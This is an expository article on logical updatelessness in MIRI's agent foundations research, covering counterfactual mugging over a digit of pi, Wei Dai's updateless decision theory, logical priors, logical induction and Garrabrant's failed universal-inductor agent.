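# Logical updatelessness as an open problem in MIRI's agent foundations research

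## Updateless decisions and facts learned by computing

A logically updateless agent acts as it would have committed to act before it worked out the results of certain computations. Some decision theorists want an ideal decision-maker to have this property. It extends the older and better understood idea of an updateless agent, which acts as it would have wanted to commit itself before it made its observations. Since about 2012, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of advanced AI, and their collaborators have tried to apply the same treatment to the results of computations, but they have no satisfactory way to do it.

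Much of the vocabulary comes from discussions on the web forum LessWrong in 2009 and 2010, most of which grew out of one puzzle about a coin.

### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagined a being called Omega that predicts people's choices and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin. In the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Omega asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives the agent $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the $10.

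Paying now looks like throwing money away, since the $100 belonged to a toss that went the other way. Before the toss, though, an agent that compared being a payer with being a refuser would have put the value of paying at

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100) = 45$$

dollars, against zero for refusing. Nesov's own stakes were $100 and $10,000, which give $4,950 by the same sum. He also took care to close the easy exits. Omega never comes back, so a reputation for paying is worth nothing, and the agent may not console itself that a copy in some parallel world collects the prize.

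The $45 depends on what else the agent thought it might meet. A commenter on Nesov's post invented a second being, No-mega, that rewards exactly the agents who would refuse to pay Omega. Another commenter calculated that with stakes in a ratio of one to ten, as here, being an agent who pays is the better bet if the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. The case for paying therefore always depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with.

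### Two versions of updateless decision theory

A policy assigns an action to every observation an agent might make. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should choose whichever policy, or whichever response to its observation, scores best by its prior rather than by its updated beliefs.

Wei Dai, another contributor to LessWrong, proposed the first version of updateless decision theory in August 2009. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes the agent as a program that larger programs, including the physical universe, call as a subroutine. When the agent receives an input, it works out how the larger programs would run for each output it could return, then returns the output whose consequences it prefers. Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a program with two runs of equal weight. The agent's answer to "heads" affects the heads run directly and the tails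 run through Omega's prediction. After hearing "heads", the agent still takes the tails run into account, because no step in the procedure removes it.

In the notation of Demski and colleagues, this first version, now called UDT 1.0, is

$$\pi^*(o) := \operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in A_o} \; E_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big)$$

Here o is the observation, A with the subscript o is the set of actions available after it, u is the agent's utility, and the expectation E uses the prior p. An agent that updates would also condition on o, averaging only over worlds in which it observes o. In the mugging, refusing scores 0 either way, but paying scores 45 without conditioning on o and −10 with it, so an agent that updates refuses.

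An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In Dai's second example, balls are drawn one at a time, without replacement, from an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent gives the probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its accuracy. The policy with the highest expected score under the prior is to give the fraction of red balls among those left in the urn, which is one half at first and four ninths if the first ball is red. Bayesian updating recommends the same answers. The two approaches differ only when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in worlds where it observes something else, as it does when a predictor is present.

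UDT 1.0 had a flaw, and Dai published a correction in February 2010. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with two buttons. An agent chooses red or green, loses its memory of having chosen, learns that this is its second turn, and chooses again. Green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. Since the two turns come with different observations, UDT 1.0 handles them one at a time. If the prior says that the other turn will probably go red, then red is the better reply, and the agent can end up with $5 when $10 was there for the taking. (Treating the other turn as independent, it presses red whenever it gives green less than a one-in-three chance there.) Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, picks all the responses together:

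$$\pi^* := \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi \in \Pi} \; E_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big)$$

where Π is the set of all policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out both versions formally, and his statement of the second brings out how little the observation has to do. The agent finds the best policy in a calculation that depends on no input at all. When an input arrives, it looks up the answer. Counterfactual mugging contains only one observation that calls for a choice, so the two versions agree on it.

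The credit is usually shared. In Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, Dai and Nesov appear as co-inventors.

### Why an agent that updates wants to bind itself

An agent is reflectively stable if it does not want to change how it makes decisions or to bind its later self. Agents that update fail this test in counterfactual mugging. Suppose such an agent learns about the game before the toss. It calculates that being a payer is worth $45. It also foresees that after heads it will recalculate, value paying at −$10, and refuse, and that Omega will predict this. It therefore has a reason to bind its later self. Nesov suggested a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it fails to pay the $100 required in his version of the game. An AI system able to edit its own code could instead rewrite the part of itself that would refuse.

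This holds for both of the best-known decision theories, causal decision theory (which rates an action by what it would bring about) and evidential decision theory (which rates it by how good the news of it would be). Threats are another example. An agent following either theory might wish it could credibly threaten costly retaliation, but once someone had defied the threat, it would choose not to carry it out. Demski and colleagues, who give this example, regard a decision theory as inconsistent, in a sense, if it recommends switching to another. They also have the practical worry that a safety property is of little use if a machine would like to remove it from itself.

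Philosophers disagree about whether it counts against a way of deciding that agents who use it would want to bind themselves in advance. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) described cases in which standard decision theory leads agents who cannot bind themselves through a series of choices to disaster. They still defended the standard theory, arguing that a rule should not be blamed for harm that affects only agents who cannot bind themselves. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) examined what that defence would imply for other debates in decision theory and concluded that it should be rejected. Someone who accepts the defence can say that an agent who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging reasons well and merely had no chance to sign a contract. Nesov designed the puzzle to challenge this point. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so only its way of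 deciding can get it the $45. An agent running UDT pays without a contract, because paying is what the contract would have required.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

The argument so far does not require the toss to be random. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), LessWrong user MBlume replaced the coin with a red or blue marble already in an urn, and asked which probability the agent should use if it had been collecting evidence about the colour for years. One commenter replied that a marble placed beforehand is as random as a coin for anyone who does not know its colour. That seems right. The marble complicates the choice of prior, but it could have been the other colour, and supposing that it was involves no contradiction.

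A logical fact is the result of a computation, or the truth of a mathematical sentence. It is fixed in advance, but an agent that has not worked it out may not know it. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, opens by asking for the digit of pi in position 10 to the power 100. The definition of pi settles the answer, and yet a reader who had to bet would sensibly give each digit about one chance in ten. This is logical uncertainty, uncertainty about logical facts that comes from limited computation. (Demski and colleagues prefer to say "computational uncertainty".)

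Nesov made the substitution himself in September 2009. In his version, Omega looks up the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for money; if it is odd, Omega pays those who would have paid had it been even. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for money. Nesov was probably not the first to think of this version, since his post grew out of a comment thread in which it came up as something already discussed. A comment under the original *Counterfactual Mugging* also refers to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran that someone named Korff had come up with the mugging and had looked at an "algorithmic" version.

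One side of the 2009 thread argued that the agent wins either way if it calculates the digit first, then refuses if the digit is even and pays if it is odd. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its money. If it is odd, a predictor that simply runs the agent will see it calculate "odd" and offer to pay, and will reward it. Nesov answered that Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were even. To find out, Omega replaces the result of the digit calculation in the agent's code with "even" and runs the altered program. The altered program refuses, so the agent gets no reward. On Nesov's view, an agent should not update on its own mathematical computations any more than on its observations.

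This surgery is hard to define in general. A coin result enters the agent's mind at one place, as an input, so Omega can find out how the agent responds to "heads" by feeding it "heads". A mathematical fact may enter anywhere, and the agent can check it. In a comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post of March 2012, one reader argued that the question "would you have paid had the digit been even and you had verified this?" has no defined answer when the digit is odd, because verification would have shown that it was odd. If the agent doesn't check, the problem is well defined again, because Omega can lie to it about the digit and see whether it pays.

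The underlying difference is that the world in which the coin lands tails is consistent, and a prior can describe it in full, whereas no consistent world has an odd 10,000th digit of pi. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so from "the digit is odd" one can derive both that Omega rewards agents who pay and that it rewards agents who refuse. To weigh that case at all, an agent must accept some of its consequences without deriving others.

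An ideal reasoner would never get into this position, because it is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows without having to compute it. Textbook probability theory assumes this by giving every provable sentence probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. With such a prior, both versions of UDT value paying at −10 and refusing at 0, so the agent refuses. It would not have wanted to commit to paying at any earlier time either, because it was never uncertain about the outcome.

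Before the calculation, an agent with limited computing power assigns even and odd a probability of one half each, values the policy of paying at $45, and would sign Nesov's contract. Afterwards it regrets having signed. UDT removes this instability for coin flips, but Dai's version does not remove it here. Dai noted in 2009 that an agent is not logically omniscient and that handling mathematical uncertainty was an open problem. His version relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies beliefs about the consequences of a choice. McAllister represents this subroutine as a function that returns probabilities, but does not specify how it works. Neither version of UDT updates on inputs, but nothing in either definition prevents the mathematical intuition from improving as the agent calculates. Once the calculation returns 8, the agent keeps its $10.

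The main text of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues against the view that nobody ought to pay for the sake of an impossible world. Suppose an AI that cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi must write a program to play the game in its place, and that this program will have all the computing power it needs. The AI must decide whether the program should pay when asked. This is equivalent to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on digits at even odds accepts, so it writes a program that pays even when the digit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. To be reflectively stable, the AI must itself behave like the program it would write. It then seems to need a "logical prior" that does not change as it learns mathematics.

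For a coin toss, the obvious prior is what the agent believed before the toss. No prior is as obvious for facts learned by computing, because the agent's beliefs after a second of computing differ from its beliefs after an hour. The agent also cannot choose a policy from a state before all computation, since comparing policies is itself a computation. It is therefore unclear which computations the agent should treat as not yet done when it chooses, and what probabilities it should then give to statements it can already refute.

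## Decision theory and logical uncertainty in MIRI's research agenda, 2012–2015

How an agent should treat the facts it learns by computing involves both decision theory and logical uncertainty. MIRI worked on both, and its technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), has a chapter on each. Neither chapter mentions counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, although people close to MIRI had been arguing about it on LessWrong for years.

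### The agenda and its reasons

Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Building one, they think, means finding an agent that dependably pursues whatever goals it has, specifying good goals formally, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They gave most space to dependable pursuit of goals, under the heading "highly reliable agent designs", because they thought it offered the most questions that people could already work on. They divided it into four topics:

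- Realistic world-models: how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself, and how to state goals about that world.
- Decision theory: what makes an action the best one available.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason well about logical facts without the computing power to settle them.
- Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge: how an agent can come to trust a successor smarter than itself, when it cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do.

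Soares and Fallenstein argue that this work should come before anyone builds a powerful system, because testing has limits. In 2002 Bird and Layzell reported that a genetic algorithm meant to evolve an oscillator had instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation of the board. A superintelligent system could find far stranger ways to reach its goals, so Soares and Fallenstein want a formal account of what problem the system should solve, as well as good test results. Their example is computer chess, for which Claude Shannon described in 1950 an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No machine could run it, but it gave programmers a standard for their shortcuts to approximate. Edgar Allan Poe, who lacked this idea, had argued in 1836 that no mechanism could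 play chess.

MIRI's researchers admit that application often comes before theory, and that people might reach superintelligence with heuristics nobody understands, but they claim that a system built that way is unlikely to be aligned. Decision theory is one of their examples. They argue that causal reasoning may be good enough to build a very capable machine and still lead it to act badly even when its goals are fine.

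### Policy selection and logical counterfactuals

A companion paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), takes two ideas from UDT. It introduces one of them, policy selection, through a blackmail case. A researcher who can perfectly predict an AI system has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The AI system can stop the virus by paying the researcher $100 million, and the researcher releases it only if certain that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, an agent using causal decision theory pays, because it would lose more by refusing. An agent that chooses between whole policies refuses to pay, because the researcher never releases the virus against an agent with that policy.

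Policy selection does not help if the researcher works from a stolen copy of the agent's original source code. A causal agent treats the copy as separate and unaffected by its own choice, so it pays. It would not rewrite itself to refuse, because it regards the copy's behaviour as already fixed. Soares and Fallenstein use this case to argue against relying on a self-improving system to repair its own decision theory. The repair would protect the system only against predictions that begin afterwards.

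The other idea, the logical counterfactual, fixes this. When the agent asks what would happen if it refused, it supposes that its algorithm outputs "refuse", so that every copy of the algorithm refuses too. But a deterministic algorithm has only one output, so supposing a different one is contradictory. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions counterpossibles.

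*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* adopts policy selection on the assumption that someone has already specified what counts as an observation for the agent, and sets the matter aside in a footnote. This is harmless when the observation is a blackmail note or a coin toss. But in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the dispute is whether the agent should treat the result of its own calculation as it treats an observation.

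### An agent that searches for proofs

One way to make logical counterfactuals precise is to draw a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm and arrows to everything that depends on it. Nobody knows how to derive such a graph from a detailed physical description of the world. It is also unclear how to include an opponent that copies the agent 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

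Soares and Fallenstein get further with formal proof. They treat the agent's algorithm A and the environment E as programs, where A returns a policy and E returns an outcome. Their procedure runs through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome o, through the policies π. It checks whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves

$$A() = \pi \;\rightarrow\; E() = o$$

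and returns the first policy for which a proof exists. In the stolen-code case the outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The procedure starts with 0 and tries paying. There is no proof, because the researcher blackmails agents that pay. It then tries refusing. There is a proof this time, because the copy would refuse as well and the researcher would leave the agent alone. The procedure returns "refuse". It never had to locate the copies, since the proof does that.

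The problem comes from using logical implication, because a statement that arithmetic refutes implies anything. Suppose A is a trivial program that always returns "low". Arithmetic proves that A does not return "medium", and therefore also proves that if A returned "medium", the best possible outcome would follow. The procedure may then recommend "medium" when "high" was better. The procedure avoids this problem when it evaluates itself. If arithmetic proved that the procedure would not choose some policy, it would also prove that choosing that policy leads to the best outcome. The procedure would find this second proof and choose the policy, so arithmetic would be inconsistent. Soares and Fallenstein credit this argument to Benson-Tilsen, but they do not think it settles whether implication is the right way to understand "what would happen if".

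They also describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which an agent does worse because it can predict the human it is playing with. The two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to at most 10, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human expects the agent to predict any choice and adapt to it, so the human writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Writing 9 would have been a much worse choice if the human had expected the agent to pick its number without first predicting the human's.

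None of this describes an agent whose mathematical knowledge grows. The procedure relies on a halting oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle because they want to define the best policy, not write a program that can run. But an agent with an oracle has no earlier stage at which it knew less and made commitments it could now honour. Like a logically omniscient agent, it refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging based on a digit of pi.

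The agent still refuses to pay when a search for short proofs replaces the oracle. Even if it cannot determine the digit, it can prove that refusing brings $0 whether the digit is odd or even, and it finds no proof that paying brings $100. To value paying at $45, it would have to give the odd case some weight, but a proof search assigns no weights.

The obvious alternative to proofs is expected utility conditional on "A returns π". If a deterministic agent is logically omniscient, this condition has probability zero for any policy the agent does not choose, so the expectation is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein thought a theory of logical uncertainty might clarify the problem, but noted that no satisfactory one existed.

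### Priors over logical sentences

UDT had needed a theory of logical uncertainty from the start, because Dai left its "mathematical intuition" unspecified. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *updateless decision theory* calls a robust theory of this kind essential to a full formalisation of UDT. Researchers hoped that a prior over the sentences of a formal language would provide one.

One construction, by Fallenstein and Paul Christiano, another researcher who worked with MIRI, produces a probability distribution over consistent theories. It starts with an empty theory and goes through all possible axioms. It skips any axiom that the theory so far already proves or refutes, and otherwise adds either the axiom or its negation at random. Demski had proposed a prior in 2012 that a computer can approximate, and Garrabrant, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, describes a later variant that samples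 programs instead of sentences. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, a LessWrong post, used a formalism of Fallenstein's to define UDT, though only as a way to assign values to actions and not as an algorithm.

Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable logical prior in 2013, but Sawin and Demski showed the same year that no computation can approximate it. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein found neither Demski's prior nor one of Christiano's fully satisfactory, and wrote that it was not yet clear which properties a logical prior should have.

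Neither 2014 paper calls for updatelessness about logical facts. The question is at most implicit in them, since they endorse choosing policies before updating and also hold that agents should be uncertain about logic. Their plan for a logical prior even conflicts with such updatelessness. A reasoner with limited computing power cannot tell which theories are consistent, so Soares and Fallenstein let it consider any assignment of true and false in which it has not yet found a contradiction, and have it discard the assignment once it finds one. Discarding refuted possibilities is a sensible way to form beliefs, but it is a form of updating. An agent that chose its policy using only the remaining assignments would refuse to pay once it had calculated the digit.

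### A bargain over a digit of pi

Wei Dai had already combined decision theory and logical uncertainty on LessWrong in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), which imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and wakes up in control of a universe. Omega explains that it calculated the millionth digit of pi and found it odd, so it made a universe that can yield 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples and gave the paperclip AI control. If the digit had been even, the universe could have yielded 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and an AI that wants only staples would have had control. The paperclip AI checks the digit and gets the same answer. The staples AI then asks for the universe. It points out that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed to give each other control, because each would prefer a half chance of 10²⁰ of what it wants to a half chance of 10¹⁰.

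Dai saw difficulties whether or not the staples AI is right. If it is right, agents should keep to deals they would have made in ignorance of facts they now know, and Dai asked whether that includes deals they would have made before they knew that 1 + 1 = 2. He also asked whether, if the staples AI is wrong, the agents should refuse to swap even while they are still ignorant. In a more practical version, two people jointly building an AI could either fix the weights on their different goals now, when they know little about what it will be able to do, or let the AI work out a fair bargain later, when it knows more.

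One commenter replied that agents who want to coordinate need to set aside only the knowledge they do not share. Both AIs know the digit, so the paperclip AI may use it and keep the universe. Dai asked what such an agent would do if, before it could calculate the digit, Omega offered to replace it with an agent that would hand over the universe. By its own reasoning at that point, it should accept. The commenter admitted to being confused, because learning the digit seemed to lower the agent's expected utility whatever the digit turned out to be, even though knowledge should not do that.

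Dai's problem prompted *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* later the same month, and a commenter there diagnosed the difficulty well. In UDT, an agent learns from an observation where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds. It can learn from a mathematical result what the worlds are like, or whether a world belongs in the collection. The value of a policy that responds to mathematical results therefore changes as those results come in, and UDT had no rule for choosing between the earlier and later valuations. The commenter leaned towards not paying in Dai's problem.

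Another suggestion in the same thread was that Omega could use proof length to decide what the agent would do if the digit were even, when it is actually odd. Both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are provable, because the premise is false. But one proof may only trace the agent's reasoning, while the other has to calculate a million digits and exploit the contradiction. Omega could go by the shorter proof. Someone quickly objected that this penalises the agent if the digit happens to have a short proof. One reply was that an agent would never have wanted to commit itself over something as transparent as 1 = 1, and so perhaps should not pay in such a case. On that view, a logical coin works like a physical coin only while it is hard to calculate compared with the agent's own behaviour.

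### A logical prior from a workshop

Slepnev brought the problem to a MIRI workshop in September 2013. As he reported in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), the aim was to design an agent that pays in the counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi but calculates the digit when offered an ordinary bet. Such an agent would have to inherit a logical prior from creators who could not do the calculation.

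Slepnev, Christiano and others first tried to adapt the random construction of theories, requiring only that each theory contain no short proof of a contradiction. They got stuck because a theory can develop so that adding either an axiom or its negation produces a short proof of a contradiction. Next they graded theories by the share of consistency requirements each satisfies, and defined A as counterfactually implying B if adding B to A does not lower the best grade available. Under that definition, the axioms of arithmetic counterfactually imply both that arithmetic is consistent and that it is inconsistent, since either statement can be added without contradiction.

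The version that Slepnev thought successful is based on proof length. It samples valid proofs at random, favoring shorter ones, and considers those that derive a statement about the resulting utility from "the agent does a". It treats the fraction of these that derive a particular utility as the probability of that utility given a. The construction also works inside an inconsistent theory, such as arithmetic plus a false claim about the billionth digit of pi. The agent can therefore average over several theories, such as one in which the digit is even and one in which it is odd.

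An agent that used this average directly would accept a straight bet on the digit without calculating it. Slepnev therefore borrowed another of Dai's ideas and had the agent choose a program to run instead of choosing an action. The best program for the bet calculates the digit and bets accordingly, and the best program for the mugging pays. He called the result UDT1.5 because he thought it might be wrong.

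Slepnev claims this only "given a suitable prior", and much depends on that condition. The agent treats the billionth digit as open because its designer put both theories on the list and gave them weights. The construction does not determine which other facts should be treated as open. It also seems to require that the contradiction in a false theory take a long proof to derive. If a theory's false axiom has a short refutation, the theory also has short proofs of absurd conclusions, which would distort the probabilities.

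### Treating consistency checks as observations

*Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (Demski, 2015) approaches the problem through an agent's wish to bind itself. Sandy and Omega want to bet on digits of pi too remote for either to know in advance. Omega would give Sandy good odds but cannot enforce payment, so it offers the bet only if it predicts that she will pay when she loses. Sandy is updateless about ordinary evidence, so she would honour a bet on a coin. But when the bet is on a digit of pi, she improves her estimate of the best policy as she calculates. Once she has proved that she lost, she rules out the case in which she won, finds that paying has negative value, and refuses. Omega foresees this and never offers the bet.

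Sandy would therefore like to freeze her current logical probabilities, but she also needs to improve them, or she will keep doubting things she has proved. Demski proposes an approach similar to UDT's treatment of evidence. The agent keeps its original prior for scoring policies, and a policy may respond to the results of consistency checks just as it responds to observations. As with ordinary evidence, the agent usually behaves much as if it had updated, though not in bets like Omega's.

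For a prior, Demski proposed sampling theories as in his 2012 construction but treating the consistency checker as a random device. The device might have a one-quarter chance of declaring a given set of sentences inconsistent at the first step, a one-eighth chance at the next, and so on, for a total of one half. The checker's actual answer is fixed, and Demski admitted that this model of it would always be very rough. He also noted that the method is circular, because it constructs a good probability distribution over logic by first assuming one. The post does not give a worked-out algorithm, and he did not know what the agent should do when several policies tie for best.

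It nevertheless directly requests updatelessness about logical facts, which the agenda had not done. A rough prior matters more here than it would for an agent that updates, because this agent never replaces the prior when it scores policies. If the prior misjudges how Omega would behave in the impossible case, later calculation will not correct the valuation. Demski continued to look for a better prior. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) attempts to construct a "logically ignorant prior" that can be updated on each theorem as the agent proves it. In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* (2016) he held that a Bayesian method of learning logical facts would more or less provide a prior for updateless use, and that such a prior would also provide the method.

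## Logical induction and the first failed construction, 2016

While Demski was looking for a prior that could take in theorems one at a time, other researchers at MIRI approached logical uncertainty through betting. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all sentences of a formal language and improves them as it computes. The algorithm was a candidate for UDT's missing "mathematical intuition", and Scott Garrabrant soon tried to use it to build a logically updateless agent. The attempt failed, and he gave the problem its current name when he explained why.

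### Beliefs as market prices

The usual defence of probability theory is the Dutch book argument, which holds that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that this standard is too demanding for a reasoner with limited computing power. A bookmaker who has calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi can take money from anyone who has not, however sensible their odds. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the argument but restricted the bookmakers' computing power too, and required only that no bookmaker be able to win an unlimited amount while risking a limited one.

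"Logical Induction" treats each logical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and has to buy and sell at that price. The price is also the reasoner's probability for the sentence, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. A slower process publishes theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has published every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. It eventually publishes every theorem, and the reasoner tries to get the prices right sooner.

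The bookmakers are traders, programs that produce a trading strategy on each day n in time polynomial in n. A strategy determines how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including today's. It must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never turns a large purchase into a large sale. The market needs this condition to handle sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents the sentence is true and worth a dollar, so traders should buy. At 50 cents or more it is false, so they should sell. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling, no price balances the market, but a trader with a continuous strategy must do nothing at some price in between.

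Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day t, the trader has risked at most t/2 dollars by then and earns 50 cents every day afterwards. The theory rules out this kind of failure.

Stating the rule in general requires a value for shares in sentences that are still open. Garrabrant and colleagues define a world as an assignment of true or false to every sentence. On day n, a world is plausible if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every published theorem true. A trader exploits the market if the set

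$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here T with the subscript i is the trader's order on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and W values a share at $1 if its sentence is true in that world. A trader can profit in this sense without ever holding a share that pays out. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but settles neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5, and once "A or B" appears among the theorems, every plausible world values them at $10 or more.

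A market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such a market for any process that publishes theorems. Their algorithm combines more and more traders from an endless list into one large trader. Each day it searches for prices that leave the large trader with no profitable order, and the search succeeds because the strategies are continuous.

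### What logical induction solved

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many of their results by describing a trader who would grow rich if the result were false. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. If the price of a theorem settled below $1, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, so the price of a theorem must settle at $1.

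Prices can also become accurate before a proof is found. For example, a slow program might only ever output 0, 1 or 2, even though this general claim has no proof in arithmetic. For each individual input, the claim can be proved by running the program, perhaps for an astronomically long time. A logical inductor learns the pattern, so that from some day on, it prices the claim about input n close to $1 by day n, however long the run would take. Where efficient traders can find no pattern in a series of claims, prices approach the frequency with which the claims are true. If distant decimal digits of pi are as hard to predict as they seem, the inductor learns to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents.

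The 2016 paper collects 17 properties that people had wanted in a theory of logical uncertainty. Logical inductors have the first 12, although the criterion directly targets only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important about reasoning with limited computing power. However, the algorithm is far too slow to use. Its guarantees also concern the long run, so a market would still be a logical inductor if someone set every price to zero on day 23.

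The 10-cent price on any particular digit of pi eventually goes to $1 or to nothing. A reasoner who wants accurate beliefs should welcome this, but a logically updateless agent needs to keep scoring policies by the earlier price.

### Universal inductors

After finishing the paper, Garrabrant turned to decision theory. He thought the most promising approach was a logically updateless version of Dai's UDT, and that logical induction gave him a new way to work on the problem. He began by changing the form of the inductor.

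UDT compares expected utilities conditional on each policy, so it needs sensible conditional probabilities. An ordinary logical inductor's prices may not provide them on a given day. An inductor that has not yet learned how "and" applies to two sentences might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B alone at 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second would give A a probability of 1,200 per cent given B. An ordinary inductor also has its theory built in, because the published theorems help to determine its prices.

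A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, with one distribution for each stage n. A program computes, for every stage and every finite string, the probability that the infinite string begins with that finite string. Garrabrant treats "the first bit is 1", "the second bit is 1" and so on as basic sentences. The probabilities of all sentences built from these with "and", "or" and "not" must satisfy the logical induction criterion for a theorem-publishing process that publishes nothing.

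To get a logical inductor for arithmetic, one assigns a bit to each basic sentence of arithmetic and conditions the distribution at stage n on the theorems published by day n. Conditioning the same distributions on the theorems of set theory gives a logical inductor for set theory, which is why Garrabrant called the distributions universal.

An infinite string lists which sentences are true, so it can serve as a possible world. Since the distributions have not been updated on any theorems, an agent could try to use one as the fixed prior Demski wanted in 2015.

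### An agent built on a universal inductor

Garrabrant described an agent along these lines in *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*. The agent outputs a single bit, which could stand for paying or refusing. One part of the agent deduces logical facts, and the other chooses a policy, a function that gives an output for each list of facts the first part might produce.

To choose, the agent sorts all the possible worlds by the policy that its decision-making part outputs in them. It can do this because the agent is a program, so its own output is one of the facts that a world settles. For each policy, the agent then takes the worlds in which it chooses that policy and averages their utility, weighting them by the universal inductor's probabilities. It selects the policy with the highest average and applies it to the list of facts that it has actually deduced. In symbols,

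$$p^* := \operatorname*{argmax}_{p \in \Pi_n} \; E_{P_n}\big(U_n(W) \mid S_n(W) = p\big)$$

where W is a world drawn from the inductor's distribution at stage n, U is its utility, S gives the policy that the agent chooses in it, and Π is the set of available policies. This is UDT 1.1 with a universal inductor as the prior and deduced facts as the observations.

In the counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi, the list of facts includes either "the digit is even" or "the digit is odd", and the policy determines whether the agent pays after "even". If the inductor gives even and odd equal weight, paying scores $45 and refusing scores zero, so the agent selects the policy of paying. When the deductive part outputs "the digit is even", the agent looks up the policy's response and pays, which the proof-searching agent of 2014 could not do.

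Garrabrant thought the proposal had many faults. One difficulty for any such design is that the agent needs good beliefs about what would follow from policies it does not choose. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen tried another way to get these beliefs, for a sequence of agents that each choose one action and observe nothing. Every trader receives a possible action as an extra input and trades as if the agent were going to take it. The inductor can then supply separate beliefs for each action, and the agent compares the expected utilities. Benson-Tilsen expected the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals, in which the agent rejects an action because of a false belief about its consequences. Traders gain or lose money only on predictions about actions that earlier agents took, so they lose nothing by making false predictions about an action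 that no agent takes.

### Why the inductor already has the digits of pi

Garrabrant focused on a fault he thought all proposals like his shared. The agent pays only if the inductor's probabilities leave the digit uncertain, but a powerful universal inductor predicts the digit confidently even if it has been given no arithmetic.

Universal inductors assign higher probability to simpler strings, meaning those with lower Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A short program can print the digits of pi forever. A string that matches pi for a very long time and then departs from it generally needs a longer program, because it must also specify where and how the change occurs. So if a string of bits starts like pi, the inductor assigns a high probability to it continuing like pi.

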